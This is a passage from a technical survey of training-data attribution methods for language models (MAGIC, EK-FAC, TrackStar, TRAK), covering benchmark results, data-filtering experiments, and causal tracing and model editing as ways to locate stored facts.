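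To find the derivatives, the method works through the training run from the last step to the first. At each step, it calculates how the examples in that batch affected the query and how the query depended on the model's state before the step. It adds up each example's contributions over the whole run. Storing every intermediate state would take too much space, so the method keeps some and recomputes the others.

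A model with a single number as its only weight shows what this adds. The number starts at 0. Training on passage A raises it to 1, and training on passage B then halves it to 0.5. In terms of the loss weights, the final value is

f = w_A(1 − 0.5w_B)

so the derivatives are 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The method correctly predicts that the final value would be 0 without A and 1 without B. It accounts for the fact that the later step halved A's effect, which the finished weights alone don't reveal. For the removal of both passages, however, it predicts 0.5 when the true value is 0, because B has nothing to halve if A is gone.

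Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC with the order of the data and the starting weights fixed. They fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B on about 300,000 instruction examples and predicted its loss on 32 exam questions. When they removed random sets of 1% of the examples, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while predictions from EK-FAC and TRAK, another gradient method, were no better than chance. For a small image classifier, the LDS was 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for existing methods. MAGIC also predicted the size of the loss, whereas the other methods' predictions were off by orders of magnitude. MAGIC's accuracy fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, as expected from a linear estimate.

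Quirke and colleagues reproduced the result with Bergson's open implementation. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times, using 50 queries. They also tested SOURCE, a cheaper approximation that divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. The table compares their results with those from two other tests of small language models:

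| Test | MAGIC | SOURCE | EK-FAC | Plain gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Quirke and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.26 | Not tested |
| GPT-2, five random seeds, EleutherAI | Not tested | 0.48 | 0.47 | Not tested |
| Pythia, 14 million parameters, Kreer and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The second row comes from a model page, EleutherAI's *GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2 with checkpoints and optimizer state*. EK-FAC scores nearly twice as high there as in the first row, although both tests fine-tuned GPT-2 on text from Wikipedia. The tests used different training settings, and the second removed half the data and used retrained models from five seeds. SOURCE was clearly better than EK-FAC in the first test and about equal to it in the second. An LDS therefore depends partly on the test as well as on the method.

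TrackStar, which compresses gradients so it can search very large datasets, scored only 0.18 in the first test. In the third test, the Bayesian method of Kreer and colleagues scored 0.11 even after a wide search for good settings. EK-FAC's lead over plain gradient similarity in that test was small compared with the standard deviations of the scores, which were more than 0.1.

### Variation between repeated experiments

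An LDS can also change when researchers repeat the same test. Kreer and colleagues ran an image-classification experiment five times with different random seeds, retraining the models and computing new attribution scores each time. EK-FAC, the Bayesian method and gradient similarity got similar LDS values within each repeat, but the values varied substantially between repeats. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions don't capture the true effect of individual examples.

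Part of the problem may be that the effect of removing data depends on the training run. If everything but the data is fixed, removing a given passage has a definite effect on the resulting model, and MAGIC can estimate it. The effect might be different for a model with other starting weights. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging MAGIC's predictions over several seeds to estimate the effect on a typical model, which multiplies the computation needed.

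For each query, the method takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the model, so 100 queries would take as much computation as 300 to 500 training runs. For a single query, it can take the least computation of the available methods. On the image classifier it took 15 minutes on one GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long, though they can then score further queries with little extra computation.

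MAGIC also needs the training run itself, not just the finished model. Many developers of open models publish only the final version, so researchers can apply MAGIC to those models only for fine-tuning they carry out themselves. Training must also respond smoothly to small changes in the weights given to training examples. Ordinary training often doesn't, so Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant to the optimizer. They also found that a few hundred preliminary training steps help, but the method then can't attribute anything to the data from those steps. All the language model tests above used fine-tuning, so they don't show how well MAGIC would work for pretraining.

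### Tests with known sources

Retraining a large model hundreds of times is impractical, so some tests plant the source of an answer in the training data and check whether a method finds it. Yu and colleagues built a benchmark called CATT in which they can change one property of the data at a time. In one task, they added new tokens to the vocabulary of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, using some as function names and others as the functions' outputs. The training documents taught, for instance, that one function returns the same output for every input, which the model can't have learned anywhere else.

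The team then made the source harder to find by stating each fact in up to 50 differently worded documents and adding distractors that used the same format as the test question but concerned an irrelevant function. It measured recall, the share of a fact's N source documents that a method ranked in its top N. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. Simple word matching did well throughout because the invented function names appeared only in relevant documents.

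Another task taught the model rules for sorting objects, such as sending stalled vehicles to a particular queue. For one question, a gradient method ranked a true source document 1,499th out of 1,500 and gave its highest token scores to the names of objects. When Yu and colleagues used the log-odds gradients described earlier, which don't shrink for confident predictions, the highest scores moved to the words that stated the outcome, and the document rose to 12th place.

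They also tested the log-odds change by retraining, using an existing set of facts, FTRACE-TREX. They removed the documents each method ranked highest, retrained with eight random seeds, and measured the drop in factual accuracy. At the largest removal size, the log-odds change increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK. For EK-FAC, the drop increased from 30% to 46% when they combined the log-odds change with counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, though restricting the tokens made little difference on this dataset.

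The log-odds score estimates the effect of a small change in the training loss less faithfully, but it is a better guide to which documents to remove. We'd expect this if a common failure is the one in the example above, where a well-learned passage has almost no gradient but retraining without it would have a large effect.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on practical tasks, and no method was best at all of them. When used to choose pretraining data, gradient similarity raised average accuracy at an early stage of training to 47.6%, from 46.7% with random selection, but took about 11 times as much computation. A simple classifier that rates how educational a document is reached 47.7% with 1.07 times the computation of random selection.

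The benchmark also tests whether methods can find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. In a harder version, the harmless set includes safe responses to unsafe requests, such as refusals. These are the results for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

| Method | Ordinary harmless examples | With safe responses to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
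| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| LESS, which compares gradients | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Similarity of internal activations | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The attribution methods misclassified many refusals as unsafe examples, apparently because the two are similar in style and subject. A refusal and a harmful answer to the same request share many words but should have opposite effects on the model.

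For factual questions, Jiao and colleagues made word matching harder by replacing names in the training facts, for example Microsoft with Google. On the same Llama model, word matching then found 24% of the sources in its top 50, compared with 49% for EK-FAC and 58% for gradient similarity. Word matching did well in CATT because the names there identified the source, which they no longer did after the replacement. Finding a document that states a fact is also a different task from finding one whose removal would change the answer.

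### When filtering does no better than chance

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee tested whether developers can remove an unwanted habit by deleting the training examples that score highest for it. They fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 model with 7 billion parameters to act as an assistant, using about 25,000 examples. They studied seven behaviors, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

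The researchers ranked the training examples using several methods, including EK-FAC, comparisons of internal activations, a linear classifier on activations (a "probe"), and ratings from another language model. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the result with removing the same number at random. For most behaviors, no method clearly beat random removal; refusal was the main exception. Only about 0.2% of the examples used words like "valid" about feelings or concerns, yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often.

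The same methods had some success when one part of the data was clearly responsible. In a test case, half of 12,000 examples contained risky financial advice, which made the model give harmful answers on other subjects too. Each method removed 6,000 examples:

| How the examples were chosen | Share of the risky advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
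| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Rating by a language model | 97% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC removed slightly more of the risky advice than the activation method but reduced misalignment much less. The gap in misalignment could be noise between training runs, or the advice that EK-FAC left in place could have been more harmful. Other results are more favorable to attribution. According to Quirke and colleagues, an earlier project used Bergson to filter data behind emergent misalignment and did at least as well as filtering with WildGuard. TAME's masking result also involved a narrow set of bad advice.

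A habit that thousands of examples reinforce is harder to remove by filtering the data. If any 2,000 of the 25,000 examples are enough to teach the model to behave like an assistant, removing the 2,500 top-ranked examples leaves more than ten times as many as it needs, so even a perfect ranking wouldn't help. Rosser and Lee found some support for this explanation. When they trained the model only on coding problems, all the behaviors except refusal still appeared, though some were weaker.

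OLMo 3 may also have learned these behaviors before fine-tuning, during a stage called mid-training that included instructions and reasoning similar to the fine-tuning data. A commenter on the post made the same point, saying that the two stages are no longer clearly distinct. When the researchers started from a version without mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for comments about feelings. Many of the effects were still small, so earlier learning seems to explain only part of the result.

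Another commenter thought fine-tuning might strengthen a whole persona through many small cues spread across the examples. Removing the examples that obviously display a trait would then leave enough cues to bring out the persona, including that trait.

The result on bold text is less certain. Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from training documents and found that the model used bold just as often. A commenter who did a quick replication with Claude's help found that removing the markers from the right documents did reduce the model's use of bold. The commenter also found bold text in 69% of the starting model's answers, compared with 29% in the original experiment, but warned that the replication could be flawed.

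Measuring the behaviors was difficult because the starting model often didn't answer like an assistant. Only 14.5% of its responses met a low standard for usable answers, compared with 49% after fine-tuning. For some behaviors, starting its response with "Okay," closed the whole gap between it and the fine-tuned model. The experiment also didn't include MAGIC, so it doesn't show whether more accurate scores would have led to better filtering.

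### Pooling noisy scores

Scores that are too noisy for single documents may still be useful when averaged over many. If the errors are independent, the noise in an average of n documents is 1/√n of the noise in one document's score. For example, if the noise in a single score is 20 times the real average influence of a category, averaging over 10,000 documents would reduce the noise to a fifth of that influence.

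In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used this approach on 5.7 million documents from OLMo 3's pretraining data. They sorted the documents into 576 groups by topic and format, such as question-and-answer forums about social life, and averaged the TrackStar scores in each group for each of four benchmarks. The averages for social reasoning had a correlation of at most 0.22 with those for the other three benchmarks, which resembled one another much more closely. Documents about literature or social life had a positive average influence on social reasoning but a negative one on science questions.

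The researchers tested the scores with unlearning, which trains a finished model to forget chosen documents. Within each topic, they compared forgetting the highest-scoring documents with forgetting random ones. Forgetting the high-scoring documents hurt performance significantly more on the social reasoning benchmark. The evidence for a larger drop was weak on scientific and technical knowledge, and there was no significant difference on social science knowledge. On science reasoning, forgetting the high-scoring documents hurt performance slightly less than forgetting random ones.

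This check mostly tests the ranking of documents within a topic, not the averages that Matlin and colleagues present as more reliable. They could test the averages by unlearning whole groups with high and low average scores and comparing the effects. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the documents in a group share. For example, a method that overrates text in the same style as the query will overrate every group with that style.

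### Single tokens

Researchers have far less evidence for single tokens. The most direct test is the biosecurity experiment by Quirke and colleagues, in which retraining without the top-scoring tokens raised the loss far more than retraining without random ones. Bergson filters tokens by setting their loss weights to zero, so they stay in the text as context. The experiment therefore supports MAGIC's scores for tokens as prediction targets, but it doesn't test the tokens' role as context. It also compares only two sets of tokens at one size. The top tokens may have had higher surprisal than the random ones, which would make them matter more whatever their scores.

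Yu and colleagues provide indirect evidence. Their methods often found source documents much better when using only the highest token scores in each document, so these scores must contain useful information. But they are position scores, which credit the place where an update arises, and Yu and colleagues caution that such scores don't measure the effect of deleting a token.

A high LDS for documents doesn't establish that scores for individual tokens are accurate either. If effects add up and training has no noise, the ordinary correlation between predicted and actual outputs over random subsets of a fixed size equals the correlation between individual scores and individual effects. But a few large effects can largely determine that correlation. Suppose two items out of 100 have effects of +10 and −10, and the other 98 have effects of +0.1 or −0.1. A method that scores the two large effects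 correctly and shuffles the scores of the rest would have a correlation of about 0.99. Most training tokens probably have relatively small effects, like those 98 items.

An LDS for tokens would be a better test. Researchers could mask the loss on many random sets of tokens, retrain each time, and compare the results with the sums of the token scores. This should be feasible with a model as small as GPT-2, which Quirke and colleagues have already retrained 400 times to test document scores. Repeating the test without the highest-scoring tokens would check whether the scores also work for less influential ones. To test the tokens' effect as context, researchers would need to replace them in the text instead of masking their loss.

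Even a token score that is correct for one training run may not be useful. Speck and Shepard found that changing a single passage, even one of random characters, makes two otherwise identical runs diverge. Removing one token could likewise change an answer for reasons unrelated to the token's meaning, and the change could have the opposite sign with another random seed. Researchers should therefore check that a token's score has the same sign across several seeds before claiming that the token taught the model something. They could also average the scores for all occurrences of "perfectly" in bad medical advice, which would be less noisy than the score of any one occurrence, and test the average by masking all of them and retraining.

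## Whether attribution scores show where knowledge is stored

If retraining confirmed that the car passage helped teach a model what water is made of, we would know where the model got the fact, but not which weights store it. A training step on the passage adjusts nearly every weight, so the fact could end up in one layer or spread over many. To find out, researchers have to examine or alter the weights, or the activations they produce.

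A passage can state a fact without having much effect on the model's answer. Reading the passage is enough to check whether it states the fact, but not whether it changes the answer, because that depends on the model.

### Passages that state a fact and passages that change the answer

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured both for a model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on C4, which has 160 billion tokens of web text in 365 million passages, and studied 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. Their method, TrackStar, calculates a gradient g for the query q and for each passage z, corrects it for curvature, and compresses it to about 65,000 numbers. The score is the cosine similarity of the two results:

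score(z, q) = g(z) · g(q) / (‖g(z)‖ ‖g(q)‖)

Dividing by the lengths matters because long, irrelevant passages tend to have large gradients. In a simpler version of the method, this step alone raised the share of facts with a supporting passage in the top ten from 1.5% to 39.3%.

The researchers measured the influence of a retrieved passage by training the finished model on it for one more step and recording how much the probability of the answer rose. They averaged this increase over the top ten passages for each fact. They ran the comparison on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts they state, and on all of C4, where another language model judged whether a passage supported the fact.

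| Method | Wikipedia: supporting text in top ten | Wikipedia: rise in probability | C4: supporting text in top ten | C4: rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, a keyword search | 77.3% | 0.41% | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko, which compares text embeddings | 79.4% | 0.31% | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90% | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was much better at finding text that states the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more than twice as much effect on the answer. Even Wikipedia sentences labeled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, less than TrackStar's passages did.

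Like Berdoz and colleagues' one-step test of DABGO, this test favors gradient-based methods. It also gives little evidence of which passages the model originally learned the fact from, because the gradient from a passage is almost zero once the model has learned it well.

Many of TrackStar's top passages contain part of the answer without stating the fact. For facts with 100 to 1,000 C4 passages that mention both names, nearly 40% of the top passages stated the fact, and about 40% more at least partly matched one of the names. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California who writes about human rights in Ethiopia. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may guess from associations between names and nationalities. If so, it can give the right answer without having stored any fact about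 Shumye's death. Other top passages are noise. For the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, for example, the top passage was an announcement for a comics podcast.

Influential text and text that states the fact overlap more in more capable models. TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, and as each model trained on more tokens. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models rely more on text that states facts, though a large gap remained at 8 billion parameters. The overlap is greatest for memorized text. When Grosse and colleagues asked their models to complete famous quotations, the 100 most influential passages all contained text nearly identical to the quotation.

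### Removing the passages that state a fact

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, tested the difference by retraining. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, to fill in missing names in about 1.56 million extracts from Wikipedia-style abstracts. They then chose 50 facts that the model got right after this training but not before, removed some of the extracts, and fine-tuned again from the same starting model. The results are averages over eight models:

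| Extracts removed | Number | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The 500 with the highest TRAK scores for each fact | 17,914 | 34% |
| The 500 best keyword matches for each fact | 18,146 | 10% |
| All those labeled as stating one of the facts | 10,780 | 12% |

The model had answered all 50 questions correctly, so its accuracy was still about 88% after it lost every extract labeled as stating one of the facts. Removing the extracts TRAK chose lowered accuracy far more. The number of extracts removed can't explain this difference, because the keyword search removed slightly more than TRAK did.

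Park and colleagues discuss three possible explanations. The labels may miss some extracts that state the facts, although the researchers doubt that this explains such a large difference. The model may also combine facts, for example working out which country has the largest pyramid from one text that places the pyramid in Giza and another that places Giza in Egypt. Or it may learn from the form of a sentence, so "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" could help it answer that a person from Korea is Korean.

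The model's original pretraining may also have contributed, as earlier training may have in Nadkarni and colleagues' experiments with edited documents. If the model had nearly learned some of these facts from web text, the extracts TRAK found would be important for producing the answer but not the source of the fact.

### Invented facts and reasoning

Using invented facts ensures that a model hasn't learned them earlier. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) wrote 3,537 Wikipedia-style articles about things that don't exist and trained nine open models on them. They then asked the models questions and tried to find the article behind each response. They disguised some questions, for instance as part of a role-play, and added decoys to the search that kept an article's topic, name and style but removed or altered the facts needed for the answer.

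The best of eleven text-search methods put a correct source in its top ten 37.3% of the time. A ranking model trained for the task, which could use the language model's activations as well as text, raised this to 52.2%. Both figures are averages over ordinary and disguised questions.

Li and colleagues describe their task as finding documents that support an answer, and treat causal influence as a separate question. The language models also trained on paraphrases of the articles, and finding a paraphrase counts as a success. A correct result therefore identifies a group of documents that state the fact, but not which one the model learned it from. The activations helped rank documents, but the experiment did not test where in the weights the facts were stored.

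For reasoning, there may be no document that states the answer. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents for two models from the company Cohere. Each model had 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The researchers searched the top 500 documents for each question's answer:

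| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The lower factual figure for the larger model may not contradict the trend in the TrackStar results. Ruis and colleagues gave the larger model more obscure questions, such as when the Beinecke Library opened, and each model's factual set included as many questions it got wrong as it got right.

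For the mathematical questions, the influential documents often showed a method instead. When the task was to find the slope of a line between two points, the top 100 documents included a formula or program for finding it in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger one. Documents that were influential for one slope question also tended to be influential for others with different numbers. The researchers also tested similar-looking questions that needed no reasoning, and these mostly didn't show the pattern, which suggests it wasn't just because the questions looked alike.

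The 5 million documents contain 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for simple arithmetic. They also found answers to individual reasoning steps in sampled documents that did not rank highly.

Their evidence that the models learned general methods is fairly strong, but it doesn't show where those methods are in the network. Like Grosse and colleagues, they scored only MLP weights, and they note that some forms of reasoning may take place in attention.

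### Dividing influence among layers

EK-FAC treats different weight matrices as unrelated, so a passage's influence splits neatly into one part per layer:

I(z) = −Σₗ vₗ · ∇ₗL(z)

Here ∇ₗL(z) is the part of the passage's gradient for the MLP weights in layer l, and vₗ is the matching part of the curvature-corrected query gradient. Grosse and colleagues computed these parts for the 500 most influential passages for each of 50 queries. On average, influence was spread almost evenly across the lower, middle and upper layers of the 52-billion-parameter model.

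Individual queries had clearer patterns. For simple facts, such as the composition of water, and for memorized quotations, most of the influence was in the upper layers. For mathematics, programming and translation, it was in the middle layers. The team also looked for the top passages using only some of the layers. For the statement that inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index, the top passage contained that phrase when they used only the upper or lower layers. When they used only the middle layers, the top passage discussed trade deficits, personal income and consumer confidence without mentioning the index.

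A layer's share measures how much the updates to that layer would help with the query, not what the layer already contains. So the upper layers' large share doesn't show that the composition of water is stored there. Their share may be large because they choose the exact words of the answer, as the team suggested when explaining the effect of word order.

The team divided the influence by token as well as by layer, but this doesn't solve the problem, because position scores also measure updates rather than what a layer stores.

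The calculation also can't test whether facts are stored in the MLPs, because it leaves out the attention weights. Grosse and colleagues excluded those weights partly because earlier work had placed factual knowledge in the MLPs, so citing the layer results as evidence for this would be circular.

The shares also depend on the accuracy of the underlying scores, and *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed relatively poorly across several tasks.

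### Tracing a fact through the network

The earlier work was Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which introduced causal tracing. This method hides part of the prompt and tests which of the model's internal states can bring the answer back. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the model normally. Record the probability of "Seattle" and the internal state at every token and layer.
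2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" should fall sharply.
3. Run the noisy prompt once more, but at one token and one layer, replace the state with the one recorded in step 1. Let the rest of the network continue from there.
4. Repeat step 3 for every token and layer.

The effect of restoring a state is often expressed as the share of the lost probability that it recovers:

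recovered share = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_normal − p_noisy)

For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring one state raised the noisy probability to 0.462, the recovered share would be 50%.

Meng and colleagues applied this to 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL. On the normal prompts, the model gave the correct answers an average probability of 27.0%. Restoring the most effective single state at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Space Needle", brought the average back up to 19.5%. Much of the information needed for the answer therefore passes through that position, well before the model produces the answer.

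*Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes a variant that separates the effect of the MLPs from that of attention. It restores a state but keeps the MLP outputs at their values from the noisy run. If restoring the state now helps much less, the MLPs must have been responsible for much of its effect.

Causal tracing intervenes on activations, not weights. The state at layer 10 includes contributions from all the layers below it, so restoring it can bring back information that any of them supplied. Experimenters also often restore several neighboring layers at once, which makes the information's source even harder to locate.

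### Editing a fact somewhere else

If causal tracing found the weights that store a fact, those would presumably be the best weights to change when replacing that fact. Meng and colleagues used their tracing results this way to design ROME, which changes one MLP weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer. ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, based on average tracing results.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this reasoning holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and then used ROME to replace each one with a false statement, trying nine different layers. They measured success by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability the edit achieved:

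edit success = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect in the edited layer and the edit's success was near zero in most layers and slightly negative, at −0.13, in layer 6. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These figures slightly overstate the case against tracing. ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also used four editing methods to erase facts, strengthen them, and make other kinds of edits. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest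 when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy prompt, the same kind of input that tracing uses.

So an edit can succeed in a layer where tracing finds little sign of the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest each layer adds information to a running total, and that a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. They think many layers could store a given fact, and that some happen to do so. They leave testing this hypothesis to later work.

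Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where the model's activations carry information about the answer, while editing shows where an intervention can change the answer, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. They also say that both MLP and attention layers can have large tracing effects, and that researchers preferred the MLPs partly because editing them worked better. If successful editing doesn't reveal where a fact was stored, that preference is weak evidence that facts are stored in the MLPs.

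Their experiments used short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so other kinds of knowledge or larger models might behave differently. Tracing results also depend on the type of network. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied a similar method to Mamba, a language model without attention. The researchers swapped the subject instead of adding noise, which keeps the text natural. For example, they replaced Michael Jordan with Pelé in a prompt about which sport he played. They found no type of state that mattered only at the early location, where they would have expected the model to recall the fact.

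Researchers still use causal tracing when they edit models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that fill in hidden words in any order. The paper describes the purpose of causal tracing as finding where the model processes information about the subject, which is a more modest aim than finding where the model stores it.

### Linking training text to attention heads

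Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, connect training text to particular weights more directly. They studied induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appears earlier in the text and "A" appears again, an induction head makes "B" more likely. Their score has the same form as an influence score, with two changes:

I_head(z) = −∇ₕm(θ)ᵀ Hₕ⁻¹ ∇ₕL(z)

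The quantity m replaces a query's log-probability and measures how strongly the head performs its function. The subscript h restricts the gradients and curvature to that head's weights.

Chen and colleagues studied four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. They scored all the training text from the period when these heads form, then trained the models through that period again. Masking the gradients of the highest-scoring samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads. Adding copies of such samples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had little effect.

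The top samples were very repetitive and included XML, LaTeX and strings of apparent nonsense. The researchers had a language model describe these patterns and write programs that generate similar text. Training on the generated text raised the head scores by 10% to 16% in the four models.

This is the best evidence in this area that an attribution score can link text to a part of a model, because the score predicted how that part would respond to retraining. But the heads did not depend on those particular high-scoring samples, which mainly affected how soon they formed. The heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the changes to the data, and masking 95% of the samples in a stretch of training did not stop them from developing.

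The link is also less specific to one head than the formula suggests. Samples that scored highly for one induction head tended to score highly for the others, and changing the amount of that text affected all of these heads. The text seems to teach a skill that several heads implement. The score also leaves out indirect effects, such as when text strengthens another head that the induction head relies on.

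The retraining experiments tested a general skill in small models. An induction head can copy "oxygen" from earlier in a prompt without storing anything about water, so the results don't show that the method could find the weights that hold a fact.

### What the scores support

For the composition of water, each kind of evidence would support a different claim:

| Evidence | What it supports | What remains unknown about storage |
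|---|---|---|
| A keyword search finds the car passage | The passage states the fact | Whether the model learned anything from it |
| The passage has a high influence score | Giving it slightly more weight in training would probably make the answer more likely | Which weights held the fact before that change |
| Accuracy falls after retraining without a group of passages | The model's answer depended on that group | Which weights the passages affected |
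| Upper layers have most of the influence | Updates to the MLPs in those layers would help most with the answer | Whether the fact is there, in other layers or in attention |
| Restoring the state at "Water" in one layer brings back the answer | That state carries information the model needs | Which earlier weights supplied the information |
| Editing one layer changes the answer | Those weights can control the answer | Whether they stored the original fact |

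An experiment that connects a fact's source with its location would have to change both the training text and the weights. Researchers could take one checkpoint and briefly fine-tune two copies of it, one on text that includes an invented fact and the other on the same text with the answer words replaced. They could then move the weights from the first copy to the second, one layer at a time. If moving a layer let the second copy answer correctly, and moving the same layer from a model trained on a different invented fact did not, that would be good evidence that the layer held what the model had learned from the answer words. If the second copy could answer only after receiving many layers together, the fact would have no single location.
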